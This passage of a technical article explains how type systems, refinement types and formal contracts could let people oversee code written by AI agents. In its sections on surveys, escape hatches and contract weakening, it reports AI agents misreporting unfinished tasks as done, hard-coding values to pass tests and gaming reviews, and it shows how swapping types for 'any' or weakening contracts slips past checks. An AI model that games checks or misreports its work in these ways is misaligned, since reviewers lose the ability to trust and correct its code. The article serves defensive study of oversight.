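# Type systems and formal contracts as oversight for software written by AI agents

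## Types, contracts and the problem of checking code written by agents

A type system sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as whole numbers, text and lists, and limits what the program may do with each kind. A contract goes further and states what must be true of a function's inputs before it runs and of its result afterwards. Programmers write both into the program as annotations, short pieces of text that a machine can check. For decades these tools mainly caught human mistakes. More recently, some computer scientists have proposed using them to supervise AI agents, language models that edit files, run tools and revise their own code over many steps. Agents now write more code than people can read line by line, so under this proposal people would read the annotations and a machine would check the code against them.

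In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who work with agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They recruited 124 through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They excluded another 380 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect. Of the 202 developers who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. In addition, 55% had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. To review the output, 63% compare it with the requirements and 56% read the diffs, which list the changed lines. Only 38% rely on automated tests or on continuous integration, which runs such tests on every change.

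The sample does not represent developers in general, and the answers record perceptions. Some of the answers are also in tension. Since 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, at least a fifth of the sample must believe that review cannot keep up and still review the code carefully. They have some reason to, because 41% of the sample said they often see agents report a task as complete when parts of it are missing or broken.

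Tests are the usual substitute for reading code, but they have known weaknesses. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that unit tests scale poorly in practice and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. An agent can also fit its code to the tests. Parallel agents at Anthropic built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and it could boot Linux. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language Lean, reports that the compiler hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. He grants that randomly generated tests would probably have caught this case. The worry is that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests.

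AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an older definition, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight well. Code can raise the second problem without the first, because a competent programmer may be able to judge any one function an agent writes but have no time to judge ten thousand. In the sense that matters for code, scalable oversight covers any method that lets people supervise AI work they could not check unaided.

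One such method is to have a second model review the first model's code. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes how OpenAI does this on all of its internal pull requests (proposed code changes). Developers react positively 80% of the time, but Trębacz warns that they may over-rely on the reviews and that models may learn to game them. Types and contracts avoid part of this difficulty because an ordinary program with fixed rules checks the code. Whether they let people oversee more code is less settled. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

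### Reading the specification instead of the program

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) explains the proposal by how it would save a senior engineer's time. Auditing 5,000 lines of agent-written Rust or C++ for memory bugs and security holes is slow, and the engineer will miss things. Suppose the agent also delivers a formal proof that the code meets a 25-line specification, the full set of contracts that says what the program must do. If a small program confirms the proof, the engineer can concentrate on the 25 lines. A verifier is a tool that proves, for all possible inputs, that code meets its specification.

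The argument rests on the claims that checking code takes less work than writing it and that a checker gives the same answer whoever wrote the code. Alastair Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains how these claims fit together. Donaldson spent twelve years on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving things about software, then moved to randomised testing because proofs did not scale. People struggle to find proofs, but a machine can easily check them. A language model can therefore propose many candidate proofs, and as long as the checker works correctly, the invalid ones waste only time and computing power.

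The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the economic case for formal verification of AI-written code. Proving the 8,700 lines of C in the operating-system kernel seL4 correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that price, Kleppmann observes, bugs cost most projects less than the proofs that would remove them. Models that write proofs make verification cheaper, and it is needed more when nobody has read the code. Kleppmann imagines developers ignoring AI-written code as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. The comparison is weaker when the specification determines little of what the program does, because the source code given to a compiler determines all of it.

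De Moura also warns that an attacker who can poison a model's training data could plant bugs designed to pass a known test suite, whereas a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model. For the same reason, de Moura wants the verifier to come from someone other than the company that sells the model. The main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. A general-purpose model rewrote it in Lean with minimal human guidance and proved that decompressing any compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original data. The theorem takes three lines to state, but someone still has to read them, because a "compressor" that stored every file at full size would also satisfy it.

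Hickey (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*. In five weeks, one researcher directed a small group of agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design sent for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey calls machine verification an "incorruptible referee" and reports no incorrect proofs in the final record. A working proof checker should accept no incorrect proofs, but that doesn't show whether the theorems were the right ones to prove. Most advocates leave that judgment to a person. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, would have a human check the question and the verifier check the answer.

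The ratio of 5,000 lines to 25 is an illustration, and real cases can save much less reading. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has about 6,000 lines of compiler, 32,000 lines of proof and 4,000 lines that define the meaning of the languages involved, according to Donaldson. Nobody needs to read the proof. But the theorem is that the compiler preserves the meaning of programs, so anyone who wants to understand that claim must read a good part of the 4,000 lines.

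Mike Dodds is a useful sceptic because he accepts much of the case for formal oversight. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes his career proving things about parsers, cryptography and protocols, most recently at the research company Galois. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* credits him and Evan Miyazono with coining the term "scalable formal oversight" for this family of ideas. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he objects that outside a few domains there is nothing precise to prove. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have clean specifications, so verifying them is possible but takes a lot of work, whereas a web browser has no such specification to verify against.

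Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF and struggled, even though the format has a published standard and many working readers. People blame the PDF reader when a file fails to open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as either good or bad, and the specification it ended up with matched neither what real readers do nor what anyone thought they should do. If proofs become easy to produce, Dodds expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they should want software to do.

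The advocates have partial answers. Kleppmann says that writing a specification is still far easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. That works for compression or sorting, but not for PDF, where the parties disagree about what counts as correct. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, which strongly favours the approach, concedes that specification is very hard even for experts and that the other problems probably have to wait for progress on it.

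In an older objection, from 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that real programs keep changing and that a modified program is no easier to verify than the original. Donaldson cites an example from seL4, where adding one feature required about a person-year of re-verification. But models are becoming good at repairing broken proofs, and Donaldson thinks the objection would be much weaker if they can do so with little help.

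A project doesn't have to specify everything, however. Dodds gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, a component of the compiler that enforces the one-line specification that the program will not produce memory errors. A program that passes may still do other unwanted things. Annotations can therefore specify more or less of a program's behavior, and how much they specify determines which errors they rule out.

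### One function written four ways

Take a function, withdraw, that receives an account balance and an amount, both in whole cents, and returns the new balance. In Python without annotations it looks like this:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance - amount
```

Python is dynamically typed. Python's *Type system concepts* explains that such a language checks the types of values at run time, just before it operates on them, and runs no type checker beforehand. If a caller passes the text "20" as the amount, the program fails only when it reaches the subtraction. If the program makes that call only on the last day of the month, the error won't appear until then.

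The typed version declares that both inputs and the result are whole numbers:

```python
def withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) -> int:
    return balance - amount
```

Before a program runs, a type checker tests whether the code uses values as their declared types allow. Statically typed languages such as Java, C++ and Rust require this check, and a program with a type error normally will not run. JavaScript and Python gained optional type checking later, JavaScript through TypeScript and Python through annotations checked by tools such as mypy. Both use gradual typing, which allows typed and untyped code in the same program by means of a dynamic type that is compatible with every other type.

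With these annotations, mypy reports the text "20" as an error before the program runs. It would also reject a function body that returned a message instead of a number. But it accepts a withdrawal of 150 from a balance of 100, because both are whole numbers.

This modest level of checking is the one that is widely popular. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* describes types as a safety net for code you did not write, and as a shared contract between developers, frameworks and AI tools. TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025. It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, because GitHub has only correlational evidence for a link and several popular frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default.

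A refinement type narrows an ordinary type by a logical condition. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) gives the notation of Liquid Haskell, a checker for Haskell, in which {x:b | p} stands for the values x of base type b that satisfy the condition p. For withdraw, both the amount and the result should lie between 0 and the balance.

```haskell
{-@ withdraw :: balance:Int
             -> {a:Int | 0 <= a && a <= balance}
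             -> {r:Int | 0 <= r && r <= balance} @-}
withdraw :: Int -> Int -> Int
withdraw balance amount = balance - amount
```

Liquid Haskell turns each use of the function into proof obligations, logical statements that must hold before it accepts the code. It passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks logical statements about numbers, arrays and text. *An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (2017) gives the central rule that a value of type {v:int | e₁} can be used where the program expects {v:int | e₂} if e₁ implies e₂ for every v.

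Say the balance is 100 and the caller has already tested that the amount lies between 0 and 50. The obligation is then

0 ≤ v ≤ 50 ⇒ 0 ≤ v ≤ 100,

which holds, so the call passes. A caller that has tested nothing would need 0 ≤ v ≤ 100 to hold for every whole number v. It fails at 150, and the checker rejects the call even if no customer ever asks for that much.

The same annotation constrains the function's body. If an agent writes balance + amount, the result can exceed the balance, so Liquid Haskell rejects the code. But if the agent returns the old balance without deducting anything, the code passes, because the result still lies between 0 and the balance.

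A full contract closes that gap. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, it reads:

```dafny
method withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (result: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
  ensures result == balance - amount
{
  result := balance - amount;
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. For any valid input, exactly one result satisfies the postcondition, so a body that can return any other number fails verification. Liquid Haskell could express this too, with the result type {r:Int | r == balance - amount}, so the difference between the two versions is how much the author chose to specify.

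| Wrong version | Untyped | Number types | Refinement type | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller passes the text "20" | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Body returns the text "done" | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Caller withdraws 150 from 100 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Body adds the amount | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Body returns the old balance | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
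| Body omits a fee that nobody wrote down | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The table covers only what happens before the program runs. Its last row is a small example of Dodds's objection. If the bank charges a fee that the contract does not mention, Dafny accepts the body that omits the fee and rejects the body that deducts it.

A program can also test its contracts while it runs, a style made well known by Eiffel, a language from the 1980s. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes contracts in code, which the program evaluates during execution, from logical contracts, which need a verifier. Run-time checks cover only the calls the program makes. With the body that returns the old balance, a run-time check would pass a withdrawal of 0 and halt the program at the first withdrawal of 20. A verifier rejects that body before the program runs.

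Tools similar to Dafny exist for other languages, including Verus for Rust and SPARK for a subset of Ada. The programmer supplies the contracts and some hints, such as loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and an SMT solver attempts the rest of the proof. The weakness of these tools is that proofs break easily. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make a successful proof fail or time out, and that production projects at Amazon Web Services have run into this. In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the author, human or agent, writes out the argument and the tool checks each step. These assistants can handle far more intricate arguments but require far more proof text.

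### Escape hatches and the trusted base

There are ways around each of these guarantees, most of them documented. An escape hatch is a language feature that makes a checker accept code without checking it. TypeScript's *Any* calls the dynamic type "any" the language's "escape clause", and mypy's *Dynamically typed code* describes Python's equivalent, Any, as a way to disable type checking locally. In the typed withdraw function, changing "amount: int" to "amount: Any" makes mypy accept the text "20" again, though the function still looks typed to someone skimming it.

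A value computed from an Any value usually has type Any too, so one Any annotation can disable checks in code far from it. A missing annotation has a similar effect, because mypy treats an unannotated parameter as Any and by default skips the bodies of functions that have no annotations.

These features exist for good reasons. Most Python code started out untyped, and *Types in Python*, written for Pyre, another Python checker, presents `Any` as part of a design that lets a team add annotations gradually. TypeScript's designers openly put simplicity and usability ahead of soundness, so a value's declared type does not guarantee its type at run time. A programmer can write `("23" as any) as number`, and the compiler will treat the text as a number from then on.

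Stronger checkers also allow code to skip checks. In Liquid Haskell, putting the keyword "assume" before a function's signature tells the tool to rely on the signature without checking the function. With "assume" before the signature of withdraw, the body that adds the amount passes, but every caller still relies on a bound that no longer holds.

Even code with no escape hatches depends on a trusted base, which is everything a guarantee relies on that the checker does not check. For Dafny, this includes the translation from program to formulas, the solver and the compiler. Donaldson's group has tested Dafny's compiler with randomly generated programs because a fault there is especially insidious. The proof is about the source code, so if the compiler silently produces wrong machine code, the proof no longer applies to the program that runs, and nothing a reviewer would read shows the fault.

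Lean checks proofs with a small kernel. De Moura wants it to be a few thousand lines, so that a person could audit all of it. Lean's developers also collect independently written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean, so that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug. The developers say Dafny's trusted base is vast by comparison.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, written by practitioners who favour the approach, lists the gaps that remain even with a small kernel. A proof may rest on an unsuitable axiom, or the prover may contain a bug that lets someone derive a contradiction and, from that, prove anything. The proof assistant ACL2 has a "trusted tag" that makes the user responsible for correctness, and with it one can prove that 1 + 1 = 3. People usually defend the tag by saying that reviewers look hard at any colleague's code that contains it, but the practitioners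 reply that the colleague may now be an AI with a tendency to cheat on its objective.

The specification is also part of the trusted base, as experience with agents already shows. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote in SPARK. Proof ruled out whole classes of defect but missed other faults, including one in an encoder for the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM. Catching those faults required standard test data, trials against other implementations and human review of the specifications.

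Whether types and contracts can serve as oversight is therefore an empirical question. It depends partly on what share of the faults in real programs these checks catch, and the faults that matter most may be more like the missing fee than the text "20". It also depends on how much people must still read after the code passes the checker, and on whether agents leave the checks intact, since the agent that writes the body of withdraw can usually edit its annotations too.

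## What the theory guarantees and where the guarantees end

When a type checker accepts a program, the conclusions a reviewer can draw depend on whether the type system is sound. In a sound system, an expression of type int can only produce a whole number. Theorists usually prove soundness in two parts. The notation ⊢ e : T means that the checker gives the expression e the type T, and e → e′ means that one step of execution turns e into e′.

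- Preservation: if ⊢ e : T and e → e′, then ⊢ e′ : T.
- Progress: if ⊢ e : T, then either e is a finished value or e → e′ for some e′.

Preservation means that running an expression never changes its type. Progress means that a well-typed program never gets stuck on an operation that makes no sense, such as multiplying a number by a list of customers. The call withdraw(100, 20) has type int, so the expressions it evaluates to, first 100 − 20 and then 80, also have type int. The program can stop only at a whole number, though it might run forever.

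Soundness does not guarantee that a program computes the right answer. If a function's type promises only a whole number, the function can return 120 when the right answer is 80 and still be well typed. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) lists other errors that survive in well-typed programs: division by zero, reading past the end of an array, a date whose day does not exist in its month, and a sorting function that returns an unsorted list.

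### Why TypeScript is unsound on purpose

TypeScript's published design goals list a sound type system as a non-goal. According to Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen in *Understanding TypeScript*, people use the language to add types to existing JavaScript libraries, and common patterns in those libraries don't fit a sound system, so the designers chose to allow those patterns.

One resulting gap is that TypeScript does not check type assertions at runtime. Suppose a function returns a Shape, and the programmer asserts that this particular shape is a Circle. Java and C# check such an assertion when the program runs. The TypeScript compiler deletes it along with all other type information, so the program can treat a Triangle as a Circle until some later operation fails.

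TypeScript's type checker also misses some errors involving function parameters. In an example from TypeScript's *Soundness*, the compiler accepts a handler written only for keyboard events, even though the calling code may also send it mouse events. A stricter compiler setting reports this error for functions. For methods, TypeScript's *FAQ (For Issue Filers)*, last edited in May 2026, still lists it as behaviour that "Looks Wrong (And Arguably Is) But Is Currently Working As Intended".

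Bierman and colleagues divided a core of TypeScript into a safe fragment, for which they proved preservation, and a layer of unsafe rules on top. They judge the whole system more than adequate for catching many bugs, but say it may not be good enough for applications that need precise guarantees, such as for security. A team that wants fewer bugs in its agents' code can therefore use TypeScript as it is, but a reviewer who skips a security-sensitive function because its types look right is relying on a guarantee that TypeScript doesn't provide.

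### How one any lets a wrong value through

The dynamic type is the largest hole. Siek, Vitousek and colleagues (2015), in *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing*, describe how a gradual checker treats it. Where an ordinary checker asks whether two types are equal, a gradual checker asks whether they are consistent, written S ~ T. The rules are short:

- any ~ T and T ~ any, for every type T;
- number ~ number, and likewise for every other basic type;
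- (S₁ → S₂) ~ (T₁ → T₂) if S₁ ~ T₁ and S₂ ~ T₂, where S₁ → S₂ is the type of functions from S₁ to S₂.

So number is consistent with any, and any is consistent with string, but number is not consistent with string. In mathematical terms the relation is symmetric but not transitive. If it were transitive, every type would be consistent with every other by way of any, and the checker would reject nothing. As it stands, a program can do in two steps what the checker forbids in one:

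```typescript
function deposit(balance: number, amount: number): number {
  return balance + amount;
}

const input: any = "20";
const balance: number = deposit(100, input);
```

The checker accepts the string "20" as an `any`, then the `any` as a number. JavaScript's plus sign joins a string to the other value instead of adding, so the new balance is the string "10020". The program doesn't crash, and if it later tests whether the balance exceeds 5,000, JavaScript converts the string back into a number and the test succeeds. The function `deposit` is fully annotated and contains no mistake, so a person who reads only that function cannot see the problem.

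Nsofor and Greenman (2025) explain in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* that a well-typed program without a dynamic type consists of parts that fit together, whereas the parts of a program with one may fit together if every dynamic value turns out to be well behaved. They counted 28,478 uses of Any in 221 Python projects that use mypy, all from before agents could have been the main authors of such code. Some uses stand in for types that mypy cannot express, such as a dictionary in which different keys hold different kinds of value, but programmers could easily have replaced others.

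### Checking at the border

A language can close this hole by checking values as they pass from untyped to typed code. The compiler inserts a cast, a run-time test that a value has the type its destination requires. The cast halts the call to deposit before the function's body runs, because "20" is not a number.

Functions are harder to test than numbers. Siek and colleagues give the example of a typed routine that estimates the slope of a function f. The routine requires f to take a number and return a number, but the f it receives is untyped and returns nothing when its input is zero or less. No algorithm can determine what an arbitrary function will return, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. The cast therefore wraps f and tests each result when f returns. The routine works at 3.0 and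 raises an error at −3.0.

Gradually typed languages differ in how much they check at run time. Gierczak (2024), in *Gradually Typed Languages Should Be Vigilant!*, contrasts "Natural" languages, which wrap a value to enforce its whole type, with "Transient" ones, which use simpler checks. A Transient check looks only at a value's outermost shape, so it can confirm that the value is a list without checking the list's elements. Both approaches slow programs down. Nsofor and Greenman report high overheads for full enforcement unless the language has special run-time support, and slowdowns of two times or more even for shape checks. Most gradual languages in use, including TypeScript and mypy, avoid these slowdowns by performing no such checks.

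Wrappers can also break working code. Reticulated Python is an experimental variant of Python that checks types at the border between typed and untyped code. When researchers used it to add types to existing Python libraries, two references to the same object sometimes compared as different because one had been wrapped.

*Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues, 2015) presents a compiler mode that restores soundness with stricter static checks and some run-time checks, and still emits plain JavaScript. This suggests that TypeScript did not have to be unsound. A team that lets agents write TypeScript could in principle adopt something similar, but the standard compiler has no such mode.

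### Precision and blame

Two theorems describe what a gradual language with border checks guarantees. Both use an ordering of types by precision. Write S ⊑ T when S is at least as precise as T:

- T ⊑ any, for every type T;
- B ⊑ B, for every basic type B;
- (S₁ → S₂) ⊑ (T₁ → T₂) if S₁ ⊑ T₁ and S₂ ⊑ T₂.

One program is at least as precise as another if the two differ only in their annotations and each annotation in the first is at least as precise as its counterpart in the second. A version of `withdraw` with the type `(int, int) → int` is more precise than one with `(int, any) → int`, which is more precise than one with `(any, any) → any`. In some pairs, such as `(int, any) → int` and `(any, int) → int`, neither version is more precise than the other.

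The first theorem concerns which side is at fault when a cast fails. *Well-typed programs can't be blamed* (Wadler and Findler, 2009) gives every cast a label p. If the value inside the cast doesn't meet the requirements of its new type, the failure is positive blame, written p. If the surrounding code misuses the value, the failure is negative blame, written p̄. For example, suppose a function that subtracts 2 from any integer is cast to a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Applied to 1, it returns −1, which is not a natural number, so the cast raises positive blame. If typed code passes an integer function to untyped code, and the untyped code calls it with `true`, the cast raises negative blame.

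The blame theorem states that if S ⊑ T, a cast from S to T never raises positive blame and a cast from T to S never raises negative blame. The more precise code is inside the first cast and outside the second, so any blame falls on the less precise code. Wadler and Findler extend precision to refinements, so that the natural numbers count as more precise than the integers, and the theorem still holds. In *Recent papers*, Wadler describes a 2025 application to calls into Java from languages such as Kotlin. These languages mark the types that allow a missing value, but in Java any object may be missing.

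A reviewer can use the theorem to narrow the search for the cause of a cast failure to the code with fewer annotations, but that code need not contain the mistake. In one of Siek and colleagues' examples, a programmer wrongly annotates a parameter as text and passes it to a partly typed function that computes common divisors. The error appears inside the divisor function, although that function is correct. An agent told to make the error go away might well edit the divisor function instead of fixing the annotation.

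The theorem does not apply to standard TypeScript or to Python checked with mypy. Neither performs the casts, so no cast can fail and there is no blame to assign.

### The gradual guarantee

The second theorem compares a program with a less annotated version of itself. Siek and colleagues call it the gradual guarantee. Suppose program e passes the checker, and e′ is the same program with less precise annotations, so that e ⊑ e′. Then:

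- e′ also passes the checker;
- if e returns a value, e′ returns the same value up to annotations, and if e runs forever, so does e′;
- if e′ returns a value, e either returns the same value up to annotations or stops at a failed cast, and if e′ runs forever, e either does too or stops at a failed cast.

*Gradual Guarantee via Step-Indexed Logical Relations in Agda* (2024), which uses a proof assistant to check the result, also shows that if the less precise program stops at a failed cast, the more precise one does too.

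Siek and colleagues wanted programmers to be able to add and remove types without surprises. The same property makes it hard for someone supervising an agent to notice when types are removed. An agent that changes `int` to `any` cannot cause a type error or make a previously successful run fail, so tests that passed will still pass. Only a comparison of the annotations themselves would show that the checker now rules out less. But a reviewer can restore correct annotations at little risk, because the program will either behave as before or stop at a cast that exposes a wrong value.

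Real languages vary in how far they have this property. Siek and colleagues proved it for a small model language, checked the main part of the proof by machine, and found in the process that the model's original 2006 definition had to change. They left open whether anyone could prove it for a full modern language. They also found counterexamples in several existing designs. In TS*, a research language that adds security checks to JavaScript, a small program made of a framework and a callback runs correctly when untyped or fully typed, but fails when only the framework has types. *Gradual Session Types* (2018), which adds gradual typing to communication protocols, proves that its own language violates both the static and run-time halves of the guarantee.

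The run-time half is easy for TypeScript because its types are absent from the JavaScript that runs. An agent can replace every type in a file with `any` without changing what the program does.

### From refinement types to logic

Refinement types offer more than plain types because they turn type checking into logic. As *Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (2018) explains, the checker first collects constraints from the code, each requiring one refined type to be a subtype of another. It then rewrites each as a proof obligation for an SMT solver.

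The rewriting uses Liquid Haskell's implication rule. *Refinement Reflection* (2017) describes the rule equivalently as set inclusion, where the other type must allow every value that the subtype allows. Conditions that the program has already tested serve as extra assumptions.

To prove that p implies q, a solver searches for values that make p true and q false. If none exist, the implication holds.

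For withdraw, write b for the balance, a for the amount and r for the result. The refinement type requires 0 ≤ a ≤ b and promises 0 ≤ r ≤ b. The correct body returns b − a, so the obligation is that for all whole numbers a, b and r,

(0 ≤ a and a ≤ b and r = b − a) ⇒ (0 ≤ r and r ≤ b).

An exception would need 0 ≤ a, a ≤ b and r = b − a, together with either r < 0 or r > b. If r < 0, then b − a < 0, so a > b, which contradicts a ≤ b. If r > b, then b − a > b, so a < 0, which contradicts 0 ≤ a. No exception exists, so the body passes.

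If the agent writes b + a instead, the obligation becomes

(0 ≤ a and a ≤ b and r = b + a) ⇒ (0 ≤ r and r ≤ b).

If b = 1 and a = 1, the left side holds with r = 2, but 2 is greater than the balance of 1, so the checker rejects the body. Any positive amount would also be a counterexample, but 0 would not, because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same result. A test suite that tried only withdrawals of 0 would therefore pass both bodies.

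Plain types fit the same scheme. Jhala and Vazou treat int as shorthand for {v:int | true}, the integers satisfying a condition that is always true. With plain annotations, the obligation for either body is that some condition implies "true". This holds whatever the body returns, so both versions pass.

The full contract replaces the postcondition 0 ≤ r ≤ b with r = b − a. The correct body meets it trivially because it returns b − a. The body that adds fails on the same input as before, a = b = 1, where it returns 2 instead of the required 0.

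### When one contract is stronger than another

If an agent edits a contract, it is possible to say exactly whether the edit weakened it. Let (P, Q) be a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q. A contract (P′, Q′) is at least as strong, and can replace it, if

P ⇒ P′, and (P and Q′) ⇒ Q.

The first condition ensures that the new contract accepts every input the old one accepted. The second ensures that, on those inputs, the new contract allows only results the old one allowed. Any function body that satisfies (P′, Q′) therefore also satisfies (P, Q). *Specification Matching of Software Components*, by Zaremski and Wing, defined several comparisons of this kind for software reuse, to determine when one component can replace another.

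The second condition includes P because the old contract does not constrain the result for inputs outside P. Suppose a new version of withdraw accepts every amount and returns 0 where the balance would otherwise go negative. Its postcondition Q′ is r = max(b − a, 0). For b = 1 and a = 2, it returns 0, whereas Q requires b − a, which is −1, so Q′ alone does not imply Q. But P excludes that withdrawal. For every withdrawal P allows, Q′ and Q require the same result, so the new contract can replace the old one.

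An edit weakens a contract if the old contract can replace the new one but not vice versa. After some edits, neither contract can replace the other, for example when the new one accepts fewer inputs but promises more about the results. The table shows the effect of three edits that weaken withdraw's full contract.

| Contract | Body that adds | Body that returns the old balance | Call that withdraws 20 from 100 |
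|---|---|---|---|
| Requires 0 ≤ a ≤ b, ensures r = b − a | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Requires 0 ≤ a ≤ b, ensures 0 ≤ r ≤ b | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Requires 0 ≤ a ≤ b, ensures true | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Requires a = 0 and b ≥ 0, ensures r = b − a | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The last row is the easiest to overlook in review because the postcondition is unchanged. When the precondition fixes the amount at 0, adding and subtracting give the same result, so a body that uses the wrong operation still satisfies the postcondition. In the extreme case, the precondition is "false", so no input satisfies it and every body passes.

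Verified callers offer some protection against an agent that weakens a contract. *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction* explains that a verifier handles a call by checking the precondition, treating everything the function may change as unknown, and then assuming the postcondition, all without using the function's body. If an agent narrows the precondition to a = 0, verification fails for every caller that withdraws a positive amount. If the agent reduces the postcondition to "true", verification fails for any caller that has to prove something about the new balance. Changing a type to `any` causes no such failures elsewhere, so a weakened contract can be easier to notice than a weakened gradual type. The protection ends at the outer edge of the verified code, where requests arrive from a website or another program and no caller has to prove anything.

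The ordering of contracts by strength matches the subtyping rule for functions in Jhala and Vazou's tutorial, which lets one function replace another if it accepts at least as much and returns something at least as specific. Both conditions can be written as logical implications, so a tool can test an edit to a contract by sending them to the same solver that checks the code. This test is one basis for measuring the weakening of contracts.

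Precision is a different order from contract strength, and the two are easy to confuse. In Python, every value belongs to the type object. If an agent changes "amount: int" to "amount: object" in withdraw, the function now claims to handle any value, which is a stronger contract, and mypy rejects the body because an arbitrary object cannot be subtracted from a number. If the agent writes "amount: Any" instead, mypy accepts both the body and every call. Both edits seem to widen the parameter, but only Any loses precision, because it switches off checking.

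### Why annotations make checking feasible

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever fail in a given way. Type checkers and verifiers get around this in part by rejecting some programs that would have run without trouble. A sound checker has to err in this direction because it must never accept a program that can fail in the way it checks for. Suppose withdraw(100, "20") is in a branch that runs only if the square of a whole number is negative. The branch never runs, but a type checker rejects the call anyway.

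Annotations also let a checker verify a program one part at a time. It checks each call against the called function's contract and each function body against its own contract, so it never has to follow execution through the whole program, and a change to one body leaves the proofs of its callers intact. A checker also cannot run a loop for every possible number of passes, but given an invariant, it only has to prove that the invariant holds at the start and that one more pass preserves it. In both cases, a human or agent has supplied a fact that the checker would otherwise have to infer.

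Even one implication can be undecidable if the conditions may be arbitrary code. Wadler and Findler allow arbitrary conditions in their refinements, so they test them at run time. Jhala and Vazou instead restrict conditions to a logic in which a solver can always reach an answer. It includes addition, comparison and "and", "or" and "not", but excludes statements about all values of some kind. Conditions may also use other functions, but the only fact about them available to the solver is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Dafny allows more, but its solver then depends on heuristics, which is one reason renaming a variable can break a proof. Besides being faster, the restricted logic helps agents because a rejection is more likely to come from a real gap between code and annotation than from the solver failing to reach an answer.

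Many properties cannot be expressed directly in the restricted logic. The programmer must then write a proof by hand, use a richer tool or leave the property out.

### What a proof leaves to people

Someone has to decide what the contract should be. The solver will prove that b − a lies between 0 and b, and just as certainly that b − a equals b − a. Neither proof shows whether the bank needs the first statement, the second, or neither because of a fee.

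People also have to judge the trusted base, and the theorems in this section add to it because most of them describe small models of languages. Bierman and colleagues proved a safe fragment of TypeScript sound, but the fragment leaves out generic types, which almost all modern TypeScript uses, and is based on a version from before the language's 1.0 release. Their work still found several inconsistencies in the specification and the compiler. The proof for withdraw covers whole numbers of unlimited size, while most programs store numbers in a fixed number of bits. The correct body is still safe with fixed-size numbers, because subtracting a smaller number from a larger one cannot overflow. A deposit function would need a separate argument, because addition can overflow.

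The guarantees also don't cover properties that nobody stated. Leavens and Naumann specify a set of integers with an operation "add", after which the set must contain the new number and be no smaller than before. One implementation stores only the lowest and highest members and treats every integer between them as a member. Adding 10 to the set containing 1, 2 and 3 therefore also adds 4 through 9. Leavens and Naumann remark that people may not expect this of a set, but the implementation satisfies the contract because the specification doesn't require "add" to leave other numbers out.

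The theory also covers only sequential programs, which do one thing at a time. Suppose two requests to withdraw 80 reach the bank at the same moment. Each reads a balance of 100 and calls withdraw with a valid amount, and each call correctly returns 20. The bank pays out 160 from an account that held 100. The contract describes a single call and does not forbid two calls from using the same balance.

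## How many past bugs a type checker would have caught

The design of a type system determines which mistakes its checker rejects, but not how often programmers make them. Researchers have estimated how often by taking bugs that programmers had already fixed and testing whether a checker would have reported them. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) did this for JavaScript, and others have since repeated the experiment for Python.

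### How a replay works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a bug that a project has fixed, and restore the code as it stood just before the fix.
2. Read the bug report and the fix, then add type annotations to the functions or blocks that the fix changed.
3. Run the type checker on the annotated code.
4. Count the bug as caught if the checker reports an error in the changed part and the annotations also suit the corrected program.

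In an example from Gao and colleagues, a function that should add two numbers receives 3 and the text "0", and JavaScript joins them into "30". The fix changes "0" to 0. From this the annotator can infer that both inputs should be numbers:

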